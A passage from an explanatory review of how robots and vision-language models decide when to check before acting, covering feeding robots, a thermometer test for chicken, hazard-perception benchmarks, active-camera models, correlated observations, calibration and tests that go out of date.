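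The robot rests the fork on the food, records the force for the first 26 milliseconds of contact and takes a picture. A neural network uses both to choose between the vertical and angled movements. Sundaresan and colleagues trained it on 300 examples that a person had labelled as hard or soft. An attempt succeeded if the food stayed on the fork for up to five seconds after the robot lifted it.

Across six plates of food, the robot succeeded in 71 percent of 69 attempts. The overall rates for the alternatives were 63 percent with touch alone, 51 percent with pictures alone and 54 percent for SPANet, an earlier system that chooses a movement from a picture taken before contact. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the researchers didn't run every method on every plate. The three plates that all four methods attempted give a fairer comparison:

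| Method | Successful attempts on the shared plates |
|---|---|
| Touch and picture | 27 of 32 (84%) |
| Touch only | 27 of 37 (73%) |
| Picture only | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| SPANet | 25 of 46 (54%) |

In the touch-only version, force readings could mislead. If the fork landed on the leafy head of a broccoli floret, the force was low even though the stem was hard. If it went through a thin slice of banana and hit the plate, the force was high even though the banana was soft. A thermometer can fail in a similar way if it passes through a thin piece of chicken and touches the hot pan.

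*SAVOR* (2025) presents a feeding robot that chooses among movements such as skewering, scooping, twirling and cutting. Researchers first record how well each movement works with a particular utensil, so the robot has evidence that a plastic fork can't skewer nuts, for example. A vision-language model then estimates each food's softness, moisture and viscosity from a picture. If the first attempt fails, a neural network revises these estimates using the images and forces recorded during the attempt, and the robot chooses again.

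On ten varied dishes, with up to three attempts per item, the robot picked up 87.3 percent of the food using *SAVOR*. FLAIR, an earlier system that chooses movements by food category, picked up 73.4 percent. Versions of *SAVOR* with only touch or only vision picked up 77.2 and 65.8 percent. The full system picked up 53.2 percent of items on the first attempt and 77.2 percent within two, partly because it learned from failed attempts. It could learn this way because a robot that fails to pick up a chicken nugget can try again. A robot couldn't check whether the nugget is safe to eat by the same method, because it would learn of its mistake only after someone had eaten it.

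Both feeding robots measure firmness to choose how to move a utensil, not to test whether food is done. Firmness could help a robot judge whether a boiled carrot is tender enough for the diner. But it would be a poor safety test for chicken, because Langsrud and colleagues found no relationship between texture and the number of bacteria killed.

### Designing a test for chicken

None of these cooking and feeding robots inserts a thermometer or cuts food open to decide whether it is safe to serve, so their success rates don't show how well a robot could plan such a test or act on the result. The movements seem feasible, since robots have pushed forks into many kinds of food and taken salt readings across a dish.

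A designer could build the test from existing advice for human cooks. For a pan of chicken breasts, the robot would follow these steps near the end of the expected cooking time:

1. Move one piece onto a clean plate kept for testing, so that the probe can't touch the hot pan.
2. Use a depth camera to find the thickest part, and insert a clean probe from the side until its sensor reaches the centre.
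3. Wait for the reading to settle, then take two more readings elsewhere in the thick part.
4. Judge the piece by its lowest reading.
5. If that reading is at least 76 °C, mark this piece as hot enough. If it is lower, return the piece to the pan and test it again later with a clean probe.
6. Repeat the test for every other piece.

The probe should go into the thickest part of the food, which the Minnesota Department of Health's *Food Thermometers* says is the slowest to cook. It must also avoid bone, fat and gristle. For a whole chicken, FSIS recommends separate readings deep in the thigh, deep in the wing and in the thickest part of the breast. When a pan holds several breasts, testing only the largest isn't enough, because pieces can reach a safe temperature at different times.

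FSIS advises taking a second reading in a burger if the first is uncertain, but it doesn't prescribe three readings for a single chicken breast. Langsrud and colleagues measured several spots in each fillet and used the lowest temperature. An average could hide a cold spot. Readings of 78, 77 and 67 °C would average 74 °C, even though one part of the chicken was still seven degrees too cool.

The 76 °C limit allows for error in the thermometer. FSIS says most food thermometers are accurate to within 2 to 4 °F, or about 1 to 2 °C, so a piece that reads 74 °C might be at 72 °C. Extra readings don't help if the thermometer always reads too high. The robot could check for this by putting the probe in ice water, where it should read 0 °C.

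A fast thermometer would keep the test short. According to FSIS, a thermocouple, which is a type of electronic thermometer, takes 2 to 5 seconds per reading and needs only about 6 millimetres of depth. Three readings in each of four breasts would take 24 to 60 seconds, plus the time to move the arm. The robot would have to consider this time when deciding whether to test. Many dial thermometers are less suitable because they average the temperature along 5 centimetres or more of the probe.

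A failed reading must not count as a pass. If the temperature never settles, or jumps in a way that suggests the probe has hit bone, the robot should keep the piece marked as unknown and try another spot. After several failures, it should turn off the burner and ask a person to check the chicken. The planner would allow serving only when every piece is known to be hot enough.

Even a correct reading of the centre's temperature doesn't show whether the outside of the meat is safe. Langsrud and colleagues found that when the centre of chicken fillets had reached 70 °C, bacteria still survived on the surface that wasn't touching the pan, even though the fillets had been turned during cooking. The researchers had added large numbers of bacteria, so the risk from ordinary chicken would usually be smaller. A designer could also require the robot to heat every surface, for example by finishing the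 chicken in a simmering sauce, but a researcher would need to measure surviving bacteria to confirm that this works.

A probe that has been in an undercooked breast can also contaminate a cooked one. The Institute of Child Nutrition's *Using a Thermometer* instructs kitchen staff to clean and sanitise the thermometer after each temperature check. The planner could record the probe as dirty after each piece and require a clean one before the next. The robot could take all three readings within one piece without cleaning the probe between them, because if any reading is too low, it returns the whole piece to the pan and tests it again.

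The robot must take the same care with everything else that touches the chicken. An undercooked piece contaminates the testing plate and the tongs, so the robot should serve the food on a clean plate with clean tongs.

Washing a probe may be harder for a robot than using it. FSIS recommends hot, soapy water but warns that most thermometers shouldn't be immersed. The robot could carry several clean probes and leave the used ones for a person to wash. It could also use a disposable indicator that changes colour at a set temperature, and read it with a camera. Or it could leave a heatproof wireless probe in the thickest breast while the meat cooks and begin the full test only when that probe reaches the limit, so that it pierces undercooked meat less often.

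## Do learned robot models know when to check?

The chicken test in the last section depends on a designer deciding that the robot should measure the temperature and writing down each step. Many newer robots have no written steps or preconditions. A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. It learns to do this mostly by copying demonstrations, and it will check before it acts only if its training has taught it to.

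The model has to detect that a check is needed and be able to carry it out, but it doesn't always have both abilities. A language model may be able to explain why chicken needs a thermometer but not to guide a probe into the meat. A VLA trained to use the probe may do so whenever someone asks, but never without being asked.

### Noticing a hazard

*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether vision-language models notice hazards while doing simulated chores. Some hazards were already part of a chore, such as a burner the robot might leave on after cooking. The researchers created others by adding objects, such as a bottle of oil on the stove. Some hazards became visible only as the robot worked. For example, a robot that had to put an apple on a plate found out that the plate was dirty when it opened the cabinet. The test included 388 hazards in 161 scenarios.

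At each step, the model receives pictures of the scene and a record of its past actions, then chooses one of 18 ready-made actions, such as opening or placing something. Each hazard has a safety condition and a time when it applies. For example, the plate must be clean before the apple goes on it, and the burner must be off at some point after the robot uses it. A robot that puts the apple on a dirty plate and wipes the plate afterwards fails, even though the final scene looks fine. About a quarter of the conditions apply before a risky step, and the rest apply after.

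The table shows results for two of the models with three kinds of prompt. The first is a general reminder to consider hazards, the second is an instruction to list the risks before planning, and the third gives the model the safety conditions.

| Model | Prompt | Tasks completed | Completed safely | Conditions met before a risky step | Conditions met after a risky step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
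| GPT-4o | General reminder | 81.3% | 33.8% | 16.7% | 81.5% |
| | List the risks first | 53.8% | 33.8% | 44.8% | 79.4% |
| | Safety conditions given | 76.3% | 67.5% | 94.1% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General reminder | 78.8% | 42.5% | 30.3% | 90.5% |
| | List the risks first | 75.0% | 52.5% | 62.9% | 84.9% |
| | Safety conditions given | 66.3% | 58.8% | 100% | 89.0% |

Lu and colleagues report that the models completed fewer than 40 percent of tasks safely, although Gemini 2.5 Pro slightly exceeded that figure. The models did worst on the conditions that apply before a risky step, which are most like testing before acting. A model can infer from its past actions that it left a burner on, but it has to look at the stove to find any oil.

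Listing the risks first made both models take more precautions before risky steps. But GPT-4o then completed far fewer tasks, so the share of tasks it completed safely didn't change.

### Seeing a danger and knowing that it matters

Lu and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is perceiving risks. Their best evidence is that the models met most of the safety conditions once the prompt listed them. Listing the conditions is much like giving a planner its preconditions, and it removes two difficulties. With "no flammable objects near the burner" in its prompt, a model no longer has to infer that oil near a burner is dangerous or work out what to look for.

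Another experiment tested perception more directly. When the researchers drew boxes around the visible objects the robot could handle, the share of hazards the models identified rose by 13.5 percentage points on average. Captions that the models wrote for themselves didn't help.

*HomeGuard* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence that both difficulties matter. The researchers gave a small vision-language model photographs of rooms along with ordinary instructions, such as heating food in a microwave that has a metal bowl inside. Without help, the model named the right danger in 33 percent of the unsafe scenes. It did so in 52 percent when the researchers marked the relevant objects, and in 48 percent when they instead gave it a list of safety principles. Marking the objects also reduced false alarms in safe scenes from 29 to 23 percent, while the principles increased them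 to 36 percent.

HomeGuard is a model trained to mark the relevant objects before it judges the danger. Its training data included pairs of edited photographs with the same instruction, but with a metal bowl in the microwave in one picture and a ceramic bowl in the other. The table compares HomeGuard with the model it was built from and with Gemini 3 Pro, on 512 unsafe scenes and 272 safe ones.

| Model | Unsafe scenes flagged | Right danger named | Safe scenes wrongly flagged |
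|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 67.6% | 33.2% | 32.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.5% | 61.0% | 25.2% |
| HomeGuard-8B | 91.0% | 74.9% | 13.1% |

Gemini 3 Pro flagged many scenes without naming the right danger. A robot that identifies the food as the danger when the problem is the bowl will test the wrong thing.

HomeGuard's warnings also raised the share of IS-Bench tasks that a robot planner, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, completed safely, from 29.5 to 45.7 percent. Part of this gain came from completing more tasks overall, but the share of completed tasks that were done safely also rose, from 48 to 62 percent.

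These experiments mostly measure whether a model recognises a visible danger, not whether it detects that information it needs is hidden. The robot with the apple has to open the cabinet anyway to get the plate, which puts the dirt in plain view. HomeGuard labels each scene safe or unsafe, but if a dark door hides the bowl in the microwave, the most useful answer would be that the robot can't tell yet and should open the door. Sripada and colleagues' system comes closer to this because it can judge a picture insufficient.

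### Warnings that come too early or too late

A robot could instead start an action and rely on a second model to stop it if something goes wrong. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 438 short videos of robots doing something dangerous at home. For each video, people marked when the robot visibly began moving towards the danger and when it became too late to stop. A warning counted as well timed if it came after the first moment and at least 200 milliseconds before the second.

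GPT-5.1 gave a well-timed warning in 14 percent of the videos. It warned too early in 38 percent and missed the danger in 29 percent. Claude Opus 4.1 missed only 10 percent but warned too early in 67 percent. Every video contained a hazard, so a model that warned at the start of every video, regardless of what the video showed, would have missed none.

An early warning is less of a problem when the robot can still run a test. The robot needs the warning before it acts, and if the warning is wrong, it loses only the time the test takes. But a model that always gives early warnings would make the robot check everything.

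Late warnings are harder to fix. Pu and colleagues built a monitor in which a small, fast model watches continuously and passes unclear cases to a larger one. The monitor still took about 3.1 seconds on average to respond, while many household accidents happen within a second. Faster models will shorten this delay, but with a risk like pouring water over a laptop, it is much safer for the robot to check before it tips the jug.

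### Choosing what to look at

A model that has detected uncertainty must still choose a check that resolves it. *Seeing What Execution Needs* (Jian and Xu, 2026) gave vision-language models twelve pictures of a simulated coffee station and had them pick the three most useful for a given command. For example, a robot needs to see the hopper, the chute and whatever will catch the grounds before it grinds coffee, and it needs to see whether the cup is lined up with the spout when it places a cup. A fixed program then attempted the action using the chosen pictures.

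The seven models succeeded in 26 to 43 percent of cases. They often picked pictures that showed the right object but not the detail the command depended on.

Jian and Xu also built a simple selector with a handwritten list of what each command requires and labels for what each camera covers. With three pictures, it succeeded 98.9 percent of the time on a test where the objects stayed the same and the commands changed. When it ignored the command, its success rate fell to 19.7 percent. It did as well with scores calculated from the pictures as with the labels, so the pictures contained the necessary information. But the selector still had its list of requirements, which the seven models had to infer.

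### Carrying out a check

*ActiveArena* (Li, Zhou et al., 2026) tests whether VLAs can find missing information and use it. A simulated two-armed humanoid stands at a semicircular table too wide to fit in one camera view. It can tilt its head and turn its torso. In each of the 35 tasks, the first camera image doesn't show everything the robot needs to finish.

| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Example | How the robot finds what it needs |
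|---|---|---|---|
| Find one object | 5 | Find a bell and press it | Turns its camera |
| Find an object and its destination | 16 | Put a cup on a coaster | Turns its camera |
| Search several times | 6 | Arrange three coloured blocks in order | Turns its camera |
| Choose after searching | 3 | Count the green blocks and press the matching button | Turns its camera |
| Handle an object | 5 | Sort a can by the date on its back | Picks the object up and turns it |

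Only the last five tasks involve interactive perception. In three of them, the robot turns one or more grey blocks to find a coloured patch on the back, and in the other two it turns a can to find a coloured label or a production date. The instructions mostly tell the robot to inspect the object, so these tasks measure whether it can carry out a check, not whether it notices that one is needed. In another task, the robot moves an "empty cup" but never has to check that the cup is empty.

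Li and colleagues trained each model on 100 demonstrations per task. They then tested it 50 times per task in scenes like those in training and 50 times in new scenes with different backgrounds, different lighting and much more clutter. Each pair of figures in the table gives the success rate in familiar scenes, then in new ones.

| Model | Keeps a memory of earlier images | 30 camera tasks | 5 handling tasks |
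|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | No | 19% / 2% | 2% / 1% |
| Fast-WAM | No | 38% / 2% | 22% / 5% |
| SaPaVe | No | 23% / 12% | 6% / 3% |
| HiF-VLA | Yes | 10% / 5% | 18% / 17% |
| MemoryVLA | Yes | 24% / 12% | 9% / 4% |
| MemER | Yes | 39% / 26% | 12% / 6% |
| ActiveArena-Plan | Yes | 66% / 49% | 28% / 25% |
| ActiveArena-OFT | Yes | 68% / 51% | 32% / 27% |

The last two models are the researchers' own. Even the best one failed about two thirds of the handling tasks in familiar scenes. Some of its successes may have been lucky, since half the cans in the date task had expired, so guessing would be right half the time. When the researchers stopped the robot from turning its head and torso, it succeeded in fewer than 1 percent of all attempts.

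Most models did much worse in new scenes. Fast-WAM's success rate on the camera tasks fell from 38 percent to 2 percent, which suggests that it had mostly learned movements suited to the training scenes. A household robot will often encounter new clutter, so its success in new scenes is a better guide to how well it would work in a home.

Li and colleagues also found that in 91.5 percent of ActiveArena-OFT's failures in familiar scenes, all the relevant objects were in view at the end. They conclude that its remaining problems lie mainly in reasoning and movement. But under their measure, an object can count as in view even when the robot can't see the information it needs, such as a date on the side of a can facing away from the camera.

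### Remembering the result

A check helps only if the robot remembers the result. In one handling task, π0.5 turned a block to see its colour, turned it back, then went back to inspecting it and never placed it on the matching pad. MemER kept the colour in memory and finished the task.

When Li and colleagues removed memory from ActiveArena-OFT, its success on the handling tasks fell from 32 to 6 percent in familiar scenes and from 27 to 6 percent in new ones.

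The choice of which images to keep also mattered, and saving one at regular intervals worked best. A version that saved an image only when the model predicted that a new stage of the task had begun succeeded in about 1 percent of handling attempts. If the model misjudges when a stage begins, it may never save the image that shows the date. Planners avoid this problem by recording the result as a fact, such as "known to be empty".

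The researchers also ran eight tasks on a real humanoid. In most of them, the robot had to search bags, drawers or clutter for an object and put it in a basket. With 20 attempts per task, ActiveArena-OFT succeeded 56 percent of the time, MemER 34 percent and π0.5 24 percent. One of the hardest tasks was finding the XL T-shirt, which required reading a size label. ActiveArena-OFT succeeded in 8 of 20 attempts and π0.5 in none.

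### Learning to move the camera

One way to improve these results is to teach looking separately. In *SaPaVe*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) first trained a model only to move a robot's head, using 200,000 examples that paired a picture and an instruction with a suitable camera movement. Such examples are relatively easy to produce because head movements are similar across robots and no recordings of arm movements are needed. They then trained the model to use the robot's arms as well, adding a separate part of the network for arm movements so that the new training wouldn't disrupt what the model had learned about looking.

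In simulation, the model succeeded in 36 percent of attempts with a fixed camera and 75 percent with a moving one. The difference was greatest when the object started out of view, where success at picking up and placing the object rose from 11 to 72 percent. When nothing blocked the view, success rose only from 74 to 85 percent.

On a real humanoid, the model succeeded in 85 percent of attempts with hidden or out-of-view objects. π0 and GR00T N1, two existing VLAs that the researchers trained to control the camera and arms together, succeeded in 45 and 54 percent. The new model's success rate was also 54 percent without the separate camera training, so that training accounts for much of its advantage.

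SaPaVe did far worse in ActiveArena, at 21 percent overall in familiar scenes and 11 percent in new ones. It had been adapted to a different robot and retrained, so the results aren't directly comparable. ActiveArena also requires the robot to remember what it saw before turning away, but SaPaVe has no memory of earlier images.

### When a better view makes the robot worse

Adding a separate looking step to a robot model that already works can make it perform worse. In *Look Before You Act*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a separate program move the camera to a better view before π0.5 began its task. They used LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks, and shifted the arm's starting position by random amounts of around 10 centimetres. The success rate fell from 46.3 percent without the camera move to 11.5 percent with it.

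The camera was on the robot's wrist, so moving it also moved the arm. π0.5 then had to start from an arm position and a view of the scene unlike those at the start of its training demonstrations. A clearer picture of the cup helped little because the model hadn't learned how to reach the cup from there. π0.5 also carries out five small movements before it takes in a new picture, so an early mistake can grow before the model can correct it.

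Geng and colleagues fixed this by changing the training data. For each recorded demonstration, they did the following:

1. They reset the scene and let the camera program move the arm to its chosen view.
2. They found the nearest arm position in the early part of the demonstration.
3. They moved the arm to that position and replayed the rest of the demonstration.
4. They kept the new recording only if the robot completed the task.

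This produced 1,736 usable recordings from 2,000 attempts. After training on them, π0.5 could continue from the positions where the camera program left it.

| Situation | π0.5 without the extra look | Extra look, no retraining | Extra look, with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal starting position | 96.8% | 48.0% | 96.6% |
| Shifted starting position | 46.3% | 11.5% | 72.7% |
| Target hidden in the first view | 18.0% | 4.2% | 45.5% |
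| Real robot, target at least partly hidden | 35 of 90 | 17 of 90 | 83 of 90 |

The researchers tried other versions on one group of ten tasks to find out whether the better view mattered, or only the extra training. Training on the views the robot would use gave 78 percent success, compared with 58 percent for random views. A version that started from the same point in each demonstration, but with an ordinary view, reached 55 percent.

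From the normal starting position, π0.5 already succeeded almost every time, and the extra look did not help. The robot looked anyway because the system always moves the camera once before it starts, without deciding whether a look is worthwhile.

Other tests could cause the same problem. After probing a chicken breast, a robot is holding a thermometer and its arm is over the pan. If every demonstration of serving begins with an empty hand beside a plate, a model may fail to serve the chicken even when the thermometer shows it is cooked. Its training needs to cover both the test and what to do afterward.

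### Why copying people may not teach testing

VLAs usually learn by imitating the movements in recorded demonstrations, but demonstrators often already know what a robot would need to check. For example, someone who has just finished their coffee puts the cup in the dishwasher without looking inside. The recording doesn't capture the person's memory of emptying the cup, so the model can't learn that this memory made looking unnecessary. If the person does glance into the cup, the robot's sensors may not record the glance.

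A recorded check may also teach a model very little if it nearly always gives the same result. Suppose a person looks into 100 cups and finds coffee in two. A model that copies the look but then treats every cup as empty will still match the person's next action 98 times, even though it hasn't learned to use what it sees.

Successful demonstrations also rarely show what happens when someone skips a check. Li and colleagues trained their real robot on 640 successful runs, and Geng and colleagues discarded every replay that failed. This is sensible for teaching a robot to complete a task, but a run in which the demonstrator skips a check and gets lucky still counts as a success. Ordinary imitation training also penalises the model for differing from the demonstration, not for the harm that would result, so the penalty for skipping a check is no larger when the cup is full than when it is empty.

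Existing data gives this argument some support. Liu and colleagues note that most robot datasets come from fixed cameras with a nearly ideal view, and that demonstrations combining camera movement with manipulation are very rare. A model trained on such data has little chance to learn to look around. People also skip checks they should make, such as taking the temperature of chicken.

ActiveArena provides evidence that imitation can teach a robot to carry out a check if the demonstrations show it. Its models learned by imitation, and the best one completed 63 percent of all tasks in familiar scenes. The demonstrations always include the necessary search, and what the search finds varies enough to matter, with equal numbers of valid and expired cans. Geng and colleagues also describe several systems that record how people direct their gaze or a camera while they work. In one of them, a person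 controls the robot's neck and arms through a virtual-reality headset.

It is less clear that imitation can teach a robot when to check. Every ActiveArena task requires a search, so a model isn't penalized for always searching. A better experiment would mix tasks that need a check with similar ones that don't, without telling the robot to inspect anything. It could also compare demonstrators who know what is in a cup with those who don't.

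The same changes could improve the training data. A designer could hide the answer from the demonstrators and show them only the robot's camera views, so they have to look for it. Half the cups could be full, so a model that ignored the result would often be wrong. HomeGuard's paired photographs apply a similar idea to hazards, since the model can determine whether the instruction is safe only from the bowl.

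To learn the consequences of skipping a check, a model also needs examples of failure or a penalty for failing, such as the points that Zhang and colleagues' robot lost for wrong answers. A robot learning this way in a real kitchen would make many mistakes, such as spilling coffee, so it would be better to start in simulation.

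## What if the test is wrong or does damage?

A robot that checks a cup before throwing it away can still make a mistake, because the check may be wrong or out of date. The check may also break the cup or spill its contents. Huang and colleagues' safety guarantee for the lunar rover assumed that every conclusive measurement was correct, which a designer can't assume in a kitchen.

### Repeated looks can share an error

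In the earlier cup example, two "empty" readings raised the robot's belief that the cup was empty from 70 to 95.5 percent and then to 99.5 percent. This assumed that errors in the two readings were independent. But if a shadow hides some milk at the bottom of the cup, it will hide the milk again in a second picture taken from the same place.

Velez, Hemann and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection*, designed a planner that allows for this. They used it on a robotic wheelchair that had to find doors and signs on the way to a goal. Its door detector often mistook windows and light fittings for doors, so the wheelchair could make a detour for a better view before accepting or rejecting each one. The planner chooses the route and decisions that minimise:

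motion cost + expected decision cost

The motion cost is the distance travelled along a route. The decision cost is the average loss from accepting false objects or rejecting real ones, given what the robot expects to know after taking that route. In the trials with the real wheelchair, the penalty for a wrong decision was equal to 16 metres of travel, and so was the reward for a right one. Each percentage point added to the chance of a right decision was therefore worth 0.32 metres, and a 3-metre detour was worthwhile only if it added more than about 9 points.

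The planner gives less weight to readings taken close together. In its simpler version, a reading counts fully if the robot is at least 3 metres from its nearest earlier viewpoint. At shorter distances, it counts for a fraction α, which is the distance divided by 3 metres:

new belief = α × (belief if the reading were independent) + (1 − α) × (old belief)

For the cup, a second "empty" reading from the same place has an α of 0, so the belief stays at 95.5 percent. Moving the camera a tenth of the full distance raises it to only 95.9 percent. To reach 99 percent, the robot has to move the camera about 88 percent of the full distance. Velez and colleagues set that distance at 3 metres for doors. It is probably much shorter for cups, but somebody would have to measure it.

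A second version of the planner learns from data how quickly the correlation fades with distance. The table shows results for the simpler version on doors and the learned version on signs. One comparison planner treats all readings as independent. The other keeps moving to the most informative viewpoint, however far away, until its confidence is high enough.

| Setting | Planner | Accepted objects that were real | Real objects accepted | Distance |
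|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, four doors | Discounts nearby readings | 53% | 76% | 138 m |
| | Treats readings as independent | 70% | 66% | 161 m |
| Simulation, two signs | Discounts nearby readings | 93% | 72% | 34 m |
| | Treats readings as independent | 54% | 43% | 23 m |
| Real wheelchair, one door | Discounts nearby readings | 70% | 70% | 92 m |
| | Ignores distance | 53% | 60% | 154 m |
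| Real wheelchair, one sign | Discounts nearby readings | 70% | 80% | 35 m |
| | Ignores distance | 100% | 100% | 103 m |

The clearest evidence comes from the simulation with two signs, where the planner that assumed readings were independent overvalued those taken close together, became too confident and made more mistakes. The results for doors are mixed, and this planner could choose only from a coarse grid of viewpoints, so correlation between readings may not explain the whole difference. The researchers didn't test this planner on the real wheelchair, where they ran only ten trials per method with doors and five with signs.

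*CLOSER* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to robots that search a home for an object, such as a bed, and must not stop at a sofa by mistake. The system keeps up to four pictures of each candidate, choosing the ones that differ most. It wrongly accepted 7.5 percent of false candidates, compared with 9.2 percent when it kept the four latest pictures and 11.4 percent when it used only the latest one. When the system couldn't tell what an object was, turning on the spot led to the right answer in 32.4 percent of cases, while approaching the object along a learned path did so in 83.6 percent and added an average of 1.7 metres of travel.

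Looking from a new angle doesn't remove every error that the camera's readings share. Suppose one full cup in 20 contains clear water that the camera can never detect, and the camera is right about all other cups. If the robot starts out 70 percent sure that a cup is empty, no number of looks can make it more than 97.9 percent sure. Lifting the cup would be a better test, because its weight doesn't depend on what the camera can see.

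### Confident answers to questions a picture can't settle

If a vision-language model sees a mug from the side and is asked whether the mug is empty, it should say that the picture doesn't show this. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, measured how often models decline to answer such questions, using ordinary photographs and equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. They asked each question directly, then asked whether the picture contained enough information to answer it.

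| Models | Prompt | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 open models | Question only | 11.4% | 0% |
| | "Is this answerable?" | 78.0% | 22.8% |
| 3 closed models | Question only | 16.3% | 2.0% |
| | "Is this answerable?" | 94.9% | 31.6% |

He and Chen had removed questions whose wording gave away whether they were answerable, so the models might do better on typical household questions. But the large effect of the prompt suggests that a robot should ask the model whether the picture can establish a fact before relying on that fact to justify an irreversible action. Some of the extra refusals will be needless, but each may only require the robot to look again.

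Models also give definite answers about hidden objects. Zhang, Wang and colleagues put furniture in front of objects in simulated rooms and asked models about the objects' position or size (*Seeing Isn't Knowing*, 2026). When less than 5 percent of an object was visible, GPT-5.4 correctly answered "cannot determine" 21.1 percent of the time, GPT-5-mini 8.4 percent and Gemini 3 Flash 51.4 percent. Prompting GPT-5-mini to consider visibility raised its figure to 30.4 percent but lowered its accuracy on answerable questions from 66.2 to 54.7 percent. Newer models may do better.

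The same researchers also tested pictures taken from angles that made objects' relative sizes misleading. A second viewpoint raised the share of correct answers from 25 to 51 percent. Adding a depth map to the original picture raised it only to 33 percent and made the misleading answer more common. This suggests that moving the camera is better than analysing the same view in more detail.

A model can be wrong even when the answer is in plain view. In an example from *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), several models had to report whether a microwave was open or closed. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 correctly said it was closed, but Doubao-Seed-1.8 got it wrong from the same first picture.

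A robot can reduce the harm from such mistakes by keeping its model's probability estimates instead of turning each one into a yes or no. Azran and Keren (2026), in *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pretrained Perception*, give the example of a robot putting away groceries. Its model estimates a 60 percent probability that the top shelf is clear and a 95 percent probability that the bottom one is. If the robot treats both shelves as clear, it may put the milk on the top shelf and knock over a hidden jar.

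Azran and Keren's method keeps the smallest set of possible scenes whose combined probability reaches a chosen threshold. If the errors are independent, there is a 57 percent chance that both shelves are clear and a 38 percent chance that only the bottom one is. With a threshold of 90 percent, the robot keeps both scenes and looks for a plan that works in either, such as putting the milk on the bottom shelf. They acknowledge that the independence assumption often fails. Glare, for example, could make the model wrong about both shelves at once.

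### Does calibration help?

The method also relies on the model's probabilities being calibrated, meaning that facts given a 90 percent probability are true nine times in ten. In *Language as a Sensor* (2026), a robot estimated where objects were from descriptions in ordinary language. When its estimates were overconfident, it did worse than if it had ignored the descriptions, because it couldn't recover after ruling out the true location. Calibrated estimates reduced such failures.

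But a model can be calibrated on average and still give the robot little help with a particular cup. If it assigns 90 percent confidence to its prediction for every cup and is correct for nine in ten, it is perfectly calibrated, but the robot can't use that confidence to tell which cups need another look.

In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this problem in a small vision-language model. They replaced the model's own description of a picture with a very different one and measured whether its confidence changed. The confidence hardly changed in about 40 percent of cases before calibration training, and in 82 to 90 percent afterwards. The questions were visual maths problems, so the figures for household pictures could differ.

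Calibration can also fail in a new home. Wu and colleagues gave one version of their system a fixed confidence threshold and trained another to recognise when an object was too distant, too small in the picture or too hidden to identify. In scenes like those used to set the threshold, the fixed-threshold version put off a decision in 81.4 percent of unclear cases and the trained version in 84.6 percent. On deliberately difficult pictures, these figures fell to 46.8 and 79.2 percent. Designers should therefore train the model on unclear views as well as adjusting its confidence.

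Robots that turn images directly into movements need calibration too. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, propose combining a model's confidence across several wordings of an instruction and rescaling it separately for different parts of a movement. This could give a robot a better estimate of whether it will succeed at a task such as picking up a cup, but that estimate doesn't show whether the cup is empty.

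### Tests that do damage

A robot may push a glass to find out whether it can move it, and knock it over. A force limit doesn't necessarily prevent this. If the glass doesn't slide, it starts to tip when:

force × height of the push > weight × radius of the base

Suppose a wine glass has a mass of 200 grams and a base with a radius of 3.5 centimetres. A push of about 0.46 newtons, 15 centimetres above the table, will tip it. The 10-newton limit that Yuan and Holladay used for mugs and cans would allow a push more than 20 times as hard. If the robot pushes at 3 centimetres, tipping the glass takes about 2.3 newtons, and with moderate friction the glass will slide first, at about 0.8 newtons. The robot should therefore push low, use a limit suited to the object and stop as soon as the glass moves.

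A robot that lifts a cup to find out whether it is full may spill the contents if it tilts the cup or lifts it quickly. To reduce this risk, it can keep the cup level, raise it about a centimetre and read the weight before lifting it further.

Starting with a gentler test can make a rougher one safer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in ten lifts of a full cup causes a spill, and that a spill loses 200 points. If there is a 30 percent chance that the cup is full, the expected spill loss from lifting it is 0.30 × 0.10 × 200 = 6 points. If the robot looks inside first and gets an "empty" reading, the chance that the cup is full falls to 4.5 percent and the expected loss to 0.9 points. If the reading is "not empty", the robot can leave the cup where it is and ask someone. Looking first doesn't help with a lidded steel flask, because the robot can't see inside.

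Some tests do damage every time. In the first chicken example, the probe's information was worth 36.4 points. If cutting the chicken open gave equally good information but took 40 points off the finished dish, the cut wouldn't be worthwhile even if it took no time. If the recipe called for sliced chicken anyway, the damage would be zero. The planner therefore needs information about what will happen to the food after the test.

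The robot should also apply its safety checks to the test. Before it pushes a glass, it should check that the glass isn't at the edge of the table. After the push, it should check the glass's position again. *Know Your Body* (2026) describes a system that controls robots with vision-language models. When the robot moves or regrasps an object, the system reassesses any relations that depended on the object's old position.

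### Results that go out of date

People can also change things after a test. Suppose a robot finds that a cup is empty, goes to fetch the bin, and returns after someone has refilled the cup. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their planner doesn't model the loss of information over time. The cup would stay marked as known to be empty, so the planner wouldn't schedule another look.

Yuan and Holladay's robot has a similar problem. It would notice if someone moved a mug, but it would have no reason to retest a mug that someone had refilled.

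A designer can fix this by giving results an expiry time. Suppose the robot is 99.5 percent sure that a cup is empty, and there is a 0.1 percent chance each minute that someone refills it. After t minutes, the probability that it is still empty is:

0.995 × 0.999^t

The probability that the cup is still empty falls below 99 percent after about five minutes. In a busier kitchen, where the chance of a refill is 1 percent each minute, it takes only about half a minute. When the test result expires, the robot deletes its "known empty" marker, so the planner adds another look before the robot can throw the cup away. Yuan and Holladay's planner would also need to delete the marker showing that the robot had tested the cup.

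Some events, such as a person reaching for the cup, should make a result expire at once. Other results never expire. "This chicken reached 76 °C at seven o'clock" stays true, but "this chicken is hot" becomes false as it cools. A robot should record the two separately, so that it doesn't serve cold chicken as hot or cook it again just because it has cooled.

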